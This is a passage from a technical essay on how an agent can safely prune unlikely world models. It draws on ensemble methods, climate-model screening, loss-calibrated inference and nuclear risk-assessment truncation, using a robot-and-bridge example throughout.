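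Acting on every member's predictions also has drawbacks. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested a method that treats a situation as unsafe whenever its ensemble's predictions differ too much. On a robot-arm task near a vase, the method had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it often stalled before finishing. The task was complicated enough that the predictions often differed, even in situations that were probably harmless.

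Ni and colleagues also found that caution can help or hurt, depending on the data. Even a small penalty for disagreement cut their agent's maze score from 43.2 to 5.0, but on one hopping task, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

### Members that share their parts

The warning formula assumes that members fail independently, but designers often save computation by building an ensemble as a single large network, the trunk, with several small output layers, or heads. If the trunk's output leaves out some feature of the bridge, none of the heads can produce a warning about it.

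Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined an ensemble of this kind, in which five heads on one trunk predict the movements of a four-legged robot. The heads' disagreement was a good guide to where the errors were large, with a rank correlation of 0.90 a hundred steps ahead, but a poor guide to their size. At that distance, the true value was within one standard deviation of the forecast only 4.6% of the time, rather than the expected 68%.

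The shared trunk was only part of the problem. At every step, the software also gave each member the ensemble's average forecast as its next starting point, which erased the differences between them. When Singh let each member continue from its own forecast, the figure rose from 4.6% to 33%. A designer can correct a constant underestimate by raising λ, but an underestimate that grows with the length of the forecast is harder to correct. Singh tested one robot and trained no policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

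Dependence between members can greatly reduce an ensemble's chance of catching a hazard. Suppose each member flags a hazard with probability 0.2. If seven members answer independently, at least one flags it 79% of the time. If a shared part forces otherwise independent members to give the same answer half the time, that falls to about 50%, and even a thousand members could not do better than 60%.

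Sharing one body among ensemble members isn't always harmful. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three reward heads on a shared body did about as well as three separate reward models and needed less training. But that result is also about average quality rather than rare dangers.

### The climate models that run hot

Climate scientists have argued in public about whether to remove ensemble members. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Its sixth phase, CMIP6, includes dozens of climate models, and several of them "run hot", meaning they predict much more warming than other evidence supports.

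The dispute is about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Sixth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a "likely" range (about 66% probability) of 2.5 to 4°C. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), a summary of their comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and his co-authors report that 18% of CMIP6 models have a sensitivity above 5°C, and that 27% exceed the most sensitive model of the previous generation.

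The hot models, unlike the cracked-bridge model, have lost credence because they predicted badly. The most sensitive ones reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing it. The statisticians' argument for Occam's window therefore applies to the hot models.

Earlier IPCC reports mostly gave all models equal weight, an approach called "model democracy". The Sixth Assessment combined three studies that weighted models by how well they matched observed warming. It then averaged these results with those of an emulator, a much simpler model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The resulting estimate of warming by 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the unweighted CMIP6 average, depending on emissions.

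The IPCC provided these adjusted projections only for global temperature and sea level. Anyone studying rainfall or heatwaves in one region still has to use the models themselves. Hausfather and his co-authors therefore propose screening models by their transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. They drop every model with a response outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. This removes 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely matches the IPCC's global temperature projections. Screening by equilibrium sensitivity has a similar effect but removes 60% of the models.

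A likely range leaves out about a third of the probability, so the screened set contains no model for outcomes that the IPCC considers quite possible. The set's average is still usable because the range is centred on the best estimate, but the set can no longer give a reliable estimate of the worst case.

A subset that gives the best central estimate may still estimate the worst case poorly. Hausfather and his co-authors want researchers to keep the hot models. They put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, and they recommend the screened models for likely outcomes and a high-sensitivity subset for studying unlikely but very harmful ones. MOPO similarly predicts with five ensemble members but uses seven to estimate uncertainty.

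### Weighting instead of removing

Suppose the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is 5%. Weighting all models equally would put it at 18%, the share of models above that level, and screening those models out would put it at zero. A researcher could instead keep every model but give the hot 18% a combined weight of 5%, so that each hot model counts about a quarter as much as each of the others. As with importance sampling, this provides plenty of simulations of extreme warming without exaggerating its probability.

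Bayesian model averaging is a more systematic way to find such weights. A program tries thousands of random sets of weights and keeps those for which the weighted models best match the assessed range of sensitivity. With 16 CMIP6 models and 15,000 sets, every model gets a weight between about 0.03 and 0.08. Equal weighting would give each model 0.0625, so the least plausible models still get about half an equal share. For the highest-emission scenario, the projected warming by the end of the century falls from about 5.5°C to about 5°C, much as it does with the screen.

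The two methods differ more in their ranges. In the lowest-emission scenario, the screened models have a wider spread than the full set, whereas the weighted models stay close to the IPCC's range. But weights based on sensitivity don't measure how well a model simulates rain or wind, so researchers who use them for a regional forecast have to check that separately.

Sensitivity is also a poor guide to many local dangers. The *Carbon Brief* article cites drought in southwestern North America, where projections vary widely for reasons largely unrelated to sensitivity. A model that warms too fast may still simulate the region's rainfall better than other models do, and a screen based on temperature would discard that information.

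Hausfather and his co-authors suggest a way to keep using hot models, which warm too fast. Researchers can compare all the models at the point where each reaches a given level of warming, such as 2°C. A hot model reaches 2°C too early, but its predictions for a world that warm may still be useful. The method doesn't estimate when that warming will occur, and its results can be misleading where the speed of warming matters.

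Climate models also share code and methods, so they provide fewer independent estimates than there are models. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a review posted by Brown, Bischof and colleagues in July 2026, describes errors that have persisted through several generations of models. For example, the models tend to make the sea surface too warm in the southeast Pacific and too cold in the North Atlantic. Averaging or reweighting cannot remove an error that nearly all the members share.

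The review also gives reasons for caution about screening the next generation of models, CMIP7. Errors in the pattern of sea surface temperatures could distort the relationship between a model's warming and its sensitivity, which would make the historical record a less reliable test of which models are too hot. CMIP7 will also focus on scenarios that specify how much carbon dioxide people emit, rather than how much is in the air, so the models will have to calculate how much the land and oceans absorb. The transient climate response takes the amount in the air as given, so a screen based on it could pass a model that gets this absorption badly wrong, or drop the only one that correctly predicts a dangerous decline in absorption.

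## Can the stakes decide which models are kept?

Stakes-aware pruning uses both credence and potential loss to choose which models to keep. The risk-sensitive particle filter did this for samples, and the same idea applies to any simplified version of an agent's beliefs. By contrast, the screen that removes hot climate models ignores how much harm each model predicts.

### Judging an approximation by its decisions

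An agent that can't compute its exact posterior, p, has to act on a simpler distribution, q. Designers usually fit q to p as closely as they can and consider decisions afterwards. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, argue that this can lead to bad decisions whenever q is inexact. Only some errors in q change what the agent does, so they propose choosing q based on the losses, which they call loss calibration.

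Their measure of an approximation is the excess risk of acting on it. Let R_p(h) be the expected loss of action h under the exact posterior, h_p the action with the lowest such loss, and h_q the action that looks best under q. Then

d_L(p‖q) = R_p(h_q) − R_p(h_p).

The quantity d_L is zero whenever q leads to an equally good action, no matter how much q differs from p. If q is a pruned posterior, d_L is the regret calculated in an earlier section, so it is at most εΔ.

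The usual measure of resemblance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), which is the average of ln(p/q) weighted by p. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that it equals d_L for one task, in which the agent publishes a probability forecast and its loss is larger when it gave the truth less probability. An approximation that is ideal for that task may be poor for running a power plant.

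### The power plant

Their example is a nuclear plant whose temperature the operator can only estimate. Shutting it down causes a moderate loss at any temperature. Keeping it running causes no loss unless the temperature is above a critical level, in which case the plant melts down. The posterior has a large hump at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical level, but the operator approximates it with a single bell curve (a Gaussian).

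The paper makes this point with a graph, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose 97% of the posterior lies in a hump centred on 300°C and 3% in a hump centred on 400°C, each with a standard deviation of 10°C. The critical temperature is 380°C, and the loss is 10 for a shutdown and 1,000 for a meltdown. The operator should therefore shut the plant down if the chance of exceeding 380°C is above 1%.

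| Distribution | Mean and standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 380°C | Expected loss if running | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Two humps | 2.9% | 29.3 | Shut down |
| Gaussian with the lowest KL(q‖p) | 300, 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | Keep running |
| Gaussian with the lowest KL(p‖q) | 303, 19.8 | 0.005% | 0.05 | Keep running |
| A loss-calibrated Gaussian | 303, 40 | 2.7% | 27 | Shut down |

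Minimising KL(q‖p) heavily penalises a curve for covering temperatures that are unlikely under the posterior, so the curve settles on the large hump. Minimising KL(p‖q) reproduces the posterior's mean and variance, but a Gaussian's tail falls so steeply that the hot hump almost disappears. With either curve, the operator keeps the plant running, at an excess risk of 29.3 − 10 = 19.3.

Any Gaussian that puts more than 1% of its probability above 380°C has an excess risk of zero. The one in the table describes normal operation badly, because it gives about a 20% chance that the temperature is within 10 degrees of 300°C, when the real chance is about 66%. Its zero excess risk also depends on the costs. If a shutdown cost 28, shutting down would still be the better choice under the exact posterior, where the expected cost of running is 29.3. Under this Gaussian the expected cost of running is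 27, so the operator would keep the plant on.

### What loss calibration has achieved

Finding the best q by this definition requires R_p, and therefore the exact posterior, which the agent can't compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues instead alternate between picking the action that looks best under q and refitting q to the posterior multiplied by the utility of that action. This utility is M minus the loss, where M is at least as large as the worst loss.

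This weighting can make a dangerous decision look better. When M is 1,000, the utility of running the example plant is 1,000 at safe temperatures and 0 in a meltdown. Once the algorithm provisionally chooses to keep the plant on, the weighting multiplies the hot part of the posterior by zero, and the new q covers only safe temperatures.

This may explain a result in Morais and Pillow's *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022). In their version of the reactor problem, two standard methods and a loss-calibrated method that used this kind of weighting all kept the reactor running. Only their new method, which adds the utility as an extra term to expectation propagation, shut it down. Expectation propagation approximates the posterior one piece at a time.

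Loss calibration also made little difference in larger tests. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues generated 100 small classification problems and scored each method from 0 (as good as the exact posterior) to 1 (always making the opposite choice). With false alarms penalized about a fifth as heavily as misses, calibration improved the score of a simple approximation from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Using a better approximation helped much more. Ordinary expectation propagation scored 0.0011, even though it ignores the losses. Morais and Pillow ran a similar experiment and found no significant difference between calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the same method.

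In *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), Cobb, Roberts and Gal applied the idea to a network that labels every pixel of images from a car's camera. Their utility function gave priority to pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Overlap in the table is the area marked in both the network's output and the correct labelling, divided by the area marked in either.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Loss-calibrated network |
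|---|---|---|
| Utility, choosing the likeliest label | 0.619 | 0.652 |
| Utility, choosing the label with the highest expected utility | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Overlap for pedestrians | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Overlap for cars | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Overlap for road | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Calibration doubled the overlap for pedestrians to 0.13, which is still low. Most of the gain in utility came from a simpler change, choosing labels by expected utility, which raised the ordinary network's score by 0.057. Calibration added another 0.009. An agent can therefore get much of the benefit by leaving its probabilities unchanged and weighing losses when it decides, provided its posterior still gives the danger some probability.

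Cobb and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of giving important cases more weight during training. In a simulated diabetes clinic, the network trained this way classified only 15% of healthy patients as healthy, compared with 76% for the ordinary network and 90% for the loss-calibrated one. None of the three classified a sick patient as healthy. The extra weight distorted the network's estimate of how common each condition was.

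*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) shows in theory that when an agent's weights are updated by a loss function, they are coherent as a rule for making decisions, but they are beliefs only if the loss is the logarithmic one that Bayes' rule implies. Likewise, an agent that prunes by stakes should use the losses to decide which models to keep, but not to change its credences.

In *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019) extend the approach to decisions where the agent chooses a number instead of picking from a list. When they predicted how often people listened to different musicians, calibration reduced the average loss by 1% to 4% and took about ten times as much computation. Losses in such problems may have no upper limit, so they replace M with a high but ordinary loss, such as one that 90% of cases stay below. In one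 version, the utility is exp(−loss/M). This version barely distinguishes a failure with a loss of 10M from a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000M, because both have a utility of nearly zero.

Changing the losses usually means repeating the whole approximation. Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, avoid this by leaving the posterior unchanged and training a separate network to correct its predictions. In one test, an image classifier could refer difficult pictures to an expert for a fee. The corrected classifier had a lower average loss than the uncorrected one at every fee they tried. But the method penalises corrections for differing from the original predictions, and the penalty is infinite if a correction gives any probability to an outcome that those predictions rule out, so the method can't restore a danger that the approximation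 has lost completely.

*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) studies predictors whose loss estimates are accurate for a class of loss functions and decision rules, which would help a designer who doesn't yet know the exact losses. For large neural networks, the main obstacle is still computation. According to the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the overhead of Bayesian methods currently keeps them from being widely adopted.

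### Keeping what the plan depends on

Researchers studying planning under partial observation reached a similar idea in a different way. An agent that tracks 30 yes-or-no features of its surroundings needs about a billion probabilities to describe its beliefs exactly. It can avoid most of this computation by treating some features as independent, but this discards the correlations between them.

In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier (2013) choose which correlations to discard by their effect on the agent's plans. Suppose a faulty machine stamps two parts, so that if one is defective, the other probably is too. If the factory processes the parts separately, ignoring this correlation makes the agent's beliefs very inaccurate but doesn't affect any decision. In other cases, ignoring even a very weak correlation can have severe consequences.

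Poupart and Boutilier's method assumes that a designer has already solved the planning problem and has a list of plans, with the value of each plan in each state. The agent follows the plan with the highest average value under its beliefs. For each plan, they compute a "switch set", which contains every plan that the agent might wrongly choose instead because it simplified its beliefs. Let B be the most value that any such switch can lose. If the agent simplifies its beliefs at every step, its total loss is at most B/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, if B is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the total loss is at most 50.

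The search for a good simplification starts by treating all features as independent, then restores correlations one at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the bound. A later method, in *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (2013), runs up to a hundred times faster. Its bounds are looser, but in tests it rarely led to worse decisions.

The delivery robot could apply the same reasoning to world models. Suppose a heavy load is worth 10 if the bridge is sound or loose and −10,000 if it is cracked, while a light load is worth 5 in every case. With credences of 0.825 in sound, 0.125 in loose and 0.05 in cracked, the robot should carry the light load. It would still choose the light load after dropping the loose-bridge model, but dropping the cracked-bridge model would make it switch to the heavy load and lose about 496 in expected value.

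The drawback is that someone has to solve the full planning problem, with every model included, before the agent can simplify anything. This is worthwhile for a robot that will make the same kind of decision thousands of times in a world whose rules don't change. It doesn't help an agent that prunes because the full problem is too large to solve.

Poupart, Ortiz and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Sampling Methods for Monitoring POMDPs*, calculate how many samples an agent needs to judge a plan. If the plan's value varies over a range R, then to keep the error in one direction below e with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

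R² ln(1/δ) / (2e²)

samples. For an error of 1 and a δ of 0.01, that is about 230 samples when R is 10, and about 230 million when R is 10,000. The agent can stop earlier if one plan is clearly ahead of the others, but near a trap the range is so wide that a clear lead takes a long time to appear.

### Scenarios that only matter in the tail

When a planner scores plans only by their worst outcomes, many scenarios have no effect on its choice. Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally likely scenarios and scores each route by its conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 1% of scenarios. Only ten scenarios then affect the score of any one route.

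The ten scenarios in the tail depend on the route, because a crack ruins the bridge crossing and a storm ruins the ferry crossing. In stochastic programming, which optimises plans against lists of random scenarios, the "risk region" contains every outcome that falls in the tail of at least one permitted plan. Here, that is 20 scenarios. The planner can merge the other 980 into one mild scenario with a probability of 0.98 without changing either route's score.

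The merged scenario has to keep that probability. If the planner deleted the 980 scenarios and renormalised, each of the 20 survivors would have a probability of 5%. The worst 1% of outcomes would then lie entirely within a route's single worst scenario, so the planner would use that scenario alone instead of averaging over ten.

This method suits investment problems, where a portfolio's loss is a simple function of market prices and an analyst can work out the risk region in advance. A robot might have to simulate every scenario under every plan to find that region, and if it has hundreds of possible routes, the region may include nearly all scenarios.

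### A test for dropping a model

The regret formula gives a test for which models the agent can drop. For each model m, let w_m be its credence and D_m an upper limit on how much worse one available action can be than another under that model. The agent may drop a set of models if their products w_m · D_m add up to no more than a chosen tolerance. Each dropped model adds at most w_m · D_m to the regret, so the agent's regret for that decision can't exceed the tolerance.

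The table applies the test to the bridge, with the same values for the loads.

| World model | Credence | Largest difference between actions | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.825 | 5 | 4.1 |
| Loose | 0.125 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Cracked | 0.050 | 10,005 | 500 |

With a tolerance of 1, the robot may drop the loose-bridge model but has to keep the cracked-bridge model. Pruning by credence would remove them in the opposite order. To drop as many models as possible, an agent should start with the model with the smallest product.

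Checking each product separately quickly finds models the agent must keep, but it isn't enough to make a cut safe. Suppose the agent divides a 10% chance of a crack among 100,000 variants. Each variant has a product of about 0.01, far below the tolerance, but the products add up to about 1,000. The limit on the sum would let the agent drop only 99 variants. To save much computation, it would have to merge variants that make the same predictions about the planned load.

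The test is only as useful as the limits D_m. If the designer knows nothing about individual models except that no loss can exceed 10,000, every model gets the same D_m. The test then becomes the fixed-share rule with a discarded mass of at most one ten-thousandth, so the stakes set the cut-off but don't help choose between models. If losses have no ceiling, a single model with an unlimited D_m fails the test at any positive credence.

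### Holding a reserve

An agent that can't bound the loss under each dropped model can still account for the discarded mass. Normally it renormalises, which amounts to assuming that the dropped models agree with the retained ones on average. In the reserve method, it leaves the retained weights as they are and treats the missing ε as one unknown model in which the action has the worst possible outcome. If W is the worst loss, the value of an action a is

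(1 − ε)U_K(a) − εW.

With an ε of 0.001 and a W of 10,000, every action that the agent hasn't checked against the dropped models gets a penalty of 10. If all actions get the same penalty, their ranking stays the same and the agent behaves as it would without one. The penalty affects the choice only if some option is exempt, such as handing the decision to a mentor known to be safe.

Suppose a heavy load now has an average value of 8 under the retained models, a light load 5, and asking the mentor 3.

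| Option | Value after renormalising | Everything charged | Mentor exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | 8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Light load | 5 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Ask the mentor | 3 | −7.0 | 3 |

With the mentor exempt, the robot asks for help. It would still carry a heavy load alone if the load were worth more than about 13, so the reserve penalizes acting alone without ruling it out. A worst-case agent that kept the same catastrophe model would refuse at any reward. The exemption can also be partial. If the mentor would also fail in a tenth of the discarded cases, asking would carry a penalty of 1, and the robot would still ask for help.

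Statisticians have used a similar method since the 1960s to protect their estimates from bad data. In the ε-contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a known distribution, and the rest comes from a distribution the analyst assumes nothing about. The lowest possible expected value is then (1 − ε) times the expected value under the known distribution plus ε times the worst possible value, which is the reserve formula. An analyst usually has to guess ε, but an agent that prunes an explicit list of models can calculate it by adding up the probabilities of the models it drops.

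Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument about flawed risk assessments has the same structure, with the chance of a flaw in place of ε. But they don't assume that a flaw always means disaster. In the example from an earlier section, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw was one in a thousand. If the chance of catastrophe were also one in a thousand when a discarded model is correct, the charge would fall from 10 to 0.01, and the robot would carry the heavy load.

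### Can anyone know what the reserve contains?

That thousandfold difference points to a serious objection. Nobody knows what share of the possibilities in a catch-all are disastrous, or which actions they would make disastrous. The dangers people already know about are a poor guide, because people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their colleagues discuss. Discovering a new danger doesn't reveal how many remain, and dividing the catch-all into categories leaves unknown possibilities in each one.

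Exempting the mentor may also be unjustified. In an unknown model, the delay from asking could be fatal, for example because the robot is carrying medicine. If the charge on each option could be anything from 0 to 10, the heavy load is worth between −2 and 8 and asking is worth between −7 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the calculation doesn't favour either option. A critic could conclude that the reserve only puts a precise number on a decision the designer made when choosing what to exempt.

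The objection is weaker for models the agent has pruned than for possibilities it never listed, because the agent once had a credence for each pruned model and can examine it again if it was stored. The agent could draw 100 of the pruned models at random, in proportion to their credence, and test the planned action under each one. If none predicts a disaster, the agent can be about 95% confident that models predicting one hold less than 3% of the discarded probability. The charge then falls from 10 to about 0.3, and the robot can carry its heavy load. If most of the discarded probability belonged to cracked-bridge models, the check would almost certainly find one.

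The agent can't run a random check of this kind on models it never generated, such as futures that a beam search didn't explore or networks that an ensemble's designers didn't train. It has no list of these models to draw from and no reliable value for ε.

### What the agent has to know first

All of these methods need someone to specify the losses. Suppose the designers forgot to count harm to pedestrians on the footpath under the bridge. In a model where a heavy load brings down only the footpath, the largest difference in loss between actions would then be 5, so the test would treat it like the sound-bridge model. A random check of the discarded models would also classify it as harmless. Pruning by credence alone might keep it by chance, but stakes-aware pruning drops it whenever its credence is low enough.

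The agent may also have to run a model to learn what it predicts, although physical limits sometimes make this unnecessary. For example, a two-kilogram robot moving at walking pace can do only limited damage under any model. In other cases, the simulation has to include the action that could cause harm. The cracked-bridge model would look harmless after a hundred simulated crossings with light loads.

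Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to find plausible but alarming theories. A search like this can show that a model is dangerous if it finds a harmful prediction, but finding none doesn't show that the model is safe, because a failed search doesn't put an upper limit on the loss.

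## How should a cut-off be chosen, and what does each level cost?

A designer who can't tell which models are dangerous can still set a cut-off if they can put a ceiling on the loss. Regret is at most the discarded probability mass, ε, times the largest loss. If the designer tolerates a regret of 0.01 per decision and the largest loss is 10,000, this allows an ε of one in a million. Whether an agent has enough compute for such a small ε depends on how many models it would have to keep.

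### The cost curve

Suppose the models have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Keeping only the first n models discards a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ, which falls below one in a million at n = 20.

Suppose the weight of the kth model is proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.64, and the terms after the nth add up to about 1/n. The discarded mass is therefore about 0.61/n, so reducing it to one in a million requires keeping about 608,000 models. The table also includes a third pattern, in which the weights fall even more slowly.

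| Discarded mass ε | Models kept if weights halve | If they fall as 1/k² | If they fall as 1/(k√k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 61 | 5,900 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 608 | 590,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 608,000 | 590 billion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 608 million | 5.9 × 10¹⁷ |

Making ε ten times smaller requires three or four more models in the first pattern, ten times as many in the second and a hundred times as many in the third. So whether an agent has enough computation to guard against unlikely dangers depends on the shape of the posterior. At an ε of 0.1, the first two patterns need almost the same number of models, and even the third needs only 59.

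The weights fell quickly in Kon Kam King and colleagues' tracking problems and slowly in one of Madigan and Raftery's regression problems. A prior that halves with every extra bit of description doesn't guarantee a fast decline, because the number of possible descriptions can double with every bit. The weights may then fall only slightly faster than 1/k, which is slower than any pattern in the table.

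### Why the shape is hard to know in advance

An agent that extrapolates from its largest weights can keep too few models. Suppose 99.9% of its credence follows the halving pattern, and the other 0.1% is spread over the same models in proportion to 1/k². The ten largest weights are then within 1% of pure halving, so the agent would probably conclude that 20 models are enough. But with 20 models, ε is about thirty times its target of one in a million. The agent needs about 600 models to meet that target.

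The agent can't calculate ε exactly either, because that requires the total weight of all the models, including those it hasn't examined. It can calculate an upper limit, but the limit is often too high to be useful. Suppose the three bridge models have 99.9% of the prior, and the robot sees 90 quiet crossings and 10 rattling ones. Multiplying each model's prior by its likelihood and adding the three products gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. An unexamined model that predicted every crossing with certainty would keep its whole prior, which could be as much as 0.1%. As far as the robot can prove, then, the unexamined models could hold nearly all of the credence. That would be surprising, but the robot can rule it out only by examining more models or by knowing something about how they were constructed.

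### Fault trees and cut sets

Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they estimate how often a plant would suffer core damage, but it isn't practical to count every way it could happen.

Analysts start with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling, back to basic events such as a stuck valve. An OR gate in the diagram means that any one of several failures is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. From the tree, a program derives the minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of failures that is just sufficient to cause the unwanted event, so that removing any one failure would prevent it. (A cut set has nothing to do with a cut-off.)

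*U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study of a plant with two pressurised-water reactors as it was in 2012. In one cut set, the power grid fails (expected 0.0123 times a year) and two circuit breakers fail to open for a shared reason (probability 0.00035). The emergency generators then can't supply the safety equipment. After four hours a battery runs out, a cooling pump loses its control power, and the core is damaged. Multiplying the two figures gives a frequency of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

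The number of cut sets grows very quickly. If an accident requires three systems to fail, and each can fail in 100 ways, there are a million combinations. *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees* (Modarres and Dezfuli, 1984) mentions trees with more than 1,000 basic events and 1,000 gates. Even then, engineers usually neglected some of the cut sets, which they call truncation. Analysts set a minimum frequency, and the program drops any cut set below it.

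### How much truncation leaves out

The reactor study shows how low that minimum has to be. It estimates that failures inside the plant or a loss of outside power would damage one reactor's core about 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 16,000 years. The ten largest cut sets make up 37% of this frequency, but it takes 3,188 to reach 95%, the share defined as significant in an American engineering standard.

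Only seven cut sets have a frequency above 10⁻⁶ a year, and an analyst who set the cut-off there would capture only a third of the total. Of the 3,188 significant cut sets, those outside the top ten average about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, so the least frequent can't be above that. To include them all, the cut-off has to be at least 5,000 times lower than the total frequency.

Between those two points, the missing share shrinks at nearly the same rate as in the last column of the cost table. If that rate continued, covering 99.9% of the frequency would take about 23 million cut sets. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, and truncation may have made the total used to calculate the 95% slightly too low. Still, the figures are some evidence that a real list of dangers can have a long tail.

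Epstein and Rauzy (2010) warn in *Can We Trust PSA?* that truncation always makes the result too optimistic and that nobody can be sure by how much. In their example, a program keeps a thousand cut sets with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ each and drops a million at 10⁻¹¹ each. The kept sets add up to 10⁻⁶ and the dropped sets to 10⁻⁵, so the program understates the risk about tenfold. The hundred cracked-bridge variants disappeared in the same way.

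Epstein and Rauzy also compared the standard method with exact results for 181 accident sequences from a large nuclear model, and found it wrong in a significant proportion of cases. Truncation is one possible cause, but the standard method also treats the successes of safety systems only roughly, and it adds the cut sets' probabilities as if no two could occur together, which makes the risk estimate too high. For example, if a system fails when any three of its six parts fail, and each part fails with probability 0.1, addition gives a failure probability of 0.02, but the exact value is 0.01585.

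Epstein and Rauzy got the exact results from binary decision diagrams, which represent all the combinations compactly instead of listing them. If the three systems with 100 failures each share no parts, for example, an analyst can calculate each system's failure probability separately and multiply the three results, using 300 numbers instead of a million combinations. Large plants have many shared parts, and the diagrams can take up too much memory, so Epstein and Rauzy had to rewrite the formulas carefully before the method worked. *Strength of ZBDD Algorithm for the Post Processing of Huge Cutsets* (Jung and Riley, 2014) describes a related algorithm that makes very low truncation limits practical, although it can produce a huge number of cut sets. An agent's designers might similarly find that a better representation saves more computation than a higher cut-off.

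### The convergence test

In its Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC tells analysts to choose a truncation limit low enough that the results are "stable with respect to further reduction in the truncation value". It also wants them to set the limit relative to the plant's total core damage frequency, so a safer plant needs a lower one. A simple way to apply this is to keep lowering the limit tenfold and recalculating until the total rises by less than a chosen percentage, such as 5%.

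The risk still missing at that point depends on the shape of the tail. If the last step added 5%, about 0.6% remains when frequencies halve from one cut set to the next, 2.3% when they fall as 1/k², and 4.3% when they fall as 1/(k√k). The test therefore works well for a smooth tail.

Lowering the limit until the total stops changing can fail when there is a gap in the tail. Suppose Epstein and Rauzy's program starts with a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which keeps the thousand larger cut sets. Lowering the limit to 5 × 10⁻¹¹ adds nothing, so the total doesn't change and the analyst stops. One more step would have added the other million cut sets and made the total eleven times larger. Requiring two stable steps in a row would have caught this case, but not one with a wider gap.

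### Hazards left out altogether

Analysts also screen out whole hazards, such as a particular kind of storm or an aircraft crash, when a rough calculation puts their contribution below a set frequency. An analyst can cautiously assume that the hazard always damages the core. If the result is still below the threshold, a detailed model isn't worth building.

A common screening threshold for older plants was 10⁻⁶ a year. One hazard just below that would add at most 1.6% to the total risk in the reactor study, but ten would add up to 16%. At a new plant with a total risk of 10⁻⁶, one screened-out hazard could double the risk, so the NRC guide notes that screening values may need adjusting for designs with much lower risk.

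Screening assumes that somebody has considered the hazard and estimated it about correctly. The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a risk model: parameter uncertainty (in its numbers), model uncertainty (in how it represents the plant), and completeness uncertainty (in what it leaves out). Completeness uncertainty covers both hazards that were screened out and hazards that nobody thought of. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, an essay by a practitioner, describes risk assessment as trying to list "all of the events we can think of" that lead to a given harm.

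Lowering the truncation limit recovers only dangers that are already in the model, at whatever probability the model gives them. It wouldn't have helped at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant, knocked out most of its backup power and led to core damage in three reactors. The operator had considered tsunamis, but had prepared for much lower waves.

A program can also drop a danger because an analyst underestimated its probability. The largest cut set in the reactor study starts with all six pumps in a cooling-water system failing together (probability about 0.00003), followed by a seal failure (probability 0.2). Hunter and colleagues had to extrapolate the first figure from 15 recorded shared failures, only one of which involved as many as three pumps, and they call such estimates highly uncertain. If an analyst had instead assumed that the pumps fail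 independently, each with a probability of 0.01, the chance of losing all six would have been 10⁻¹², and the cut set's frequency 2 × 10⁻¹³. The program would probably have dropped the plant's largest single source of risk, and a convergence test would not have detected the error.

### What an agent can borrow

Testing a cut-off by lowering it suits an agent well, because the test doesn't require knowing the posterior's shape beforehand. The agent should also consider every known kind of hazard before dropping any, which it could do by checking at least one model of each kind before it prunes.

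Other parts of the practice need to change because world models predict losses of very different sizes. All the cut sets in a core damage calculation lead to the same outcome, so ranking them by frequency also ranks them by expected harm. Suppose a heavy load earns 5 more than a light one, and the robot chooses the heavy load both when ε is 10⁻⁴ and when it is 10⁻⁵. One model with a credence of 9 × 10⁻⁶ predicts that the heavy load will cause a loss of 1,000,000. The robot may have dropped this model both times, although its expected loss of 9 is greater than the gain of 5. Lowering the cut-off tends to reveal danger that is spread over many models at different levels of credence. To catch a single model that is just below the last cut-off and predicts a very large loss, the agent needs a ceiling on the loss or the earlier test, which multiplies each model's weight by its loss.

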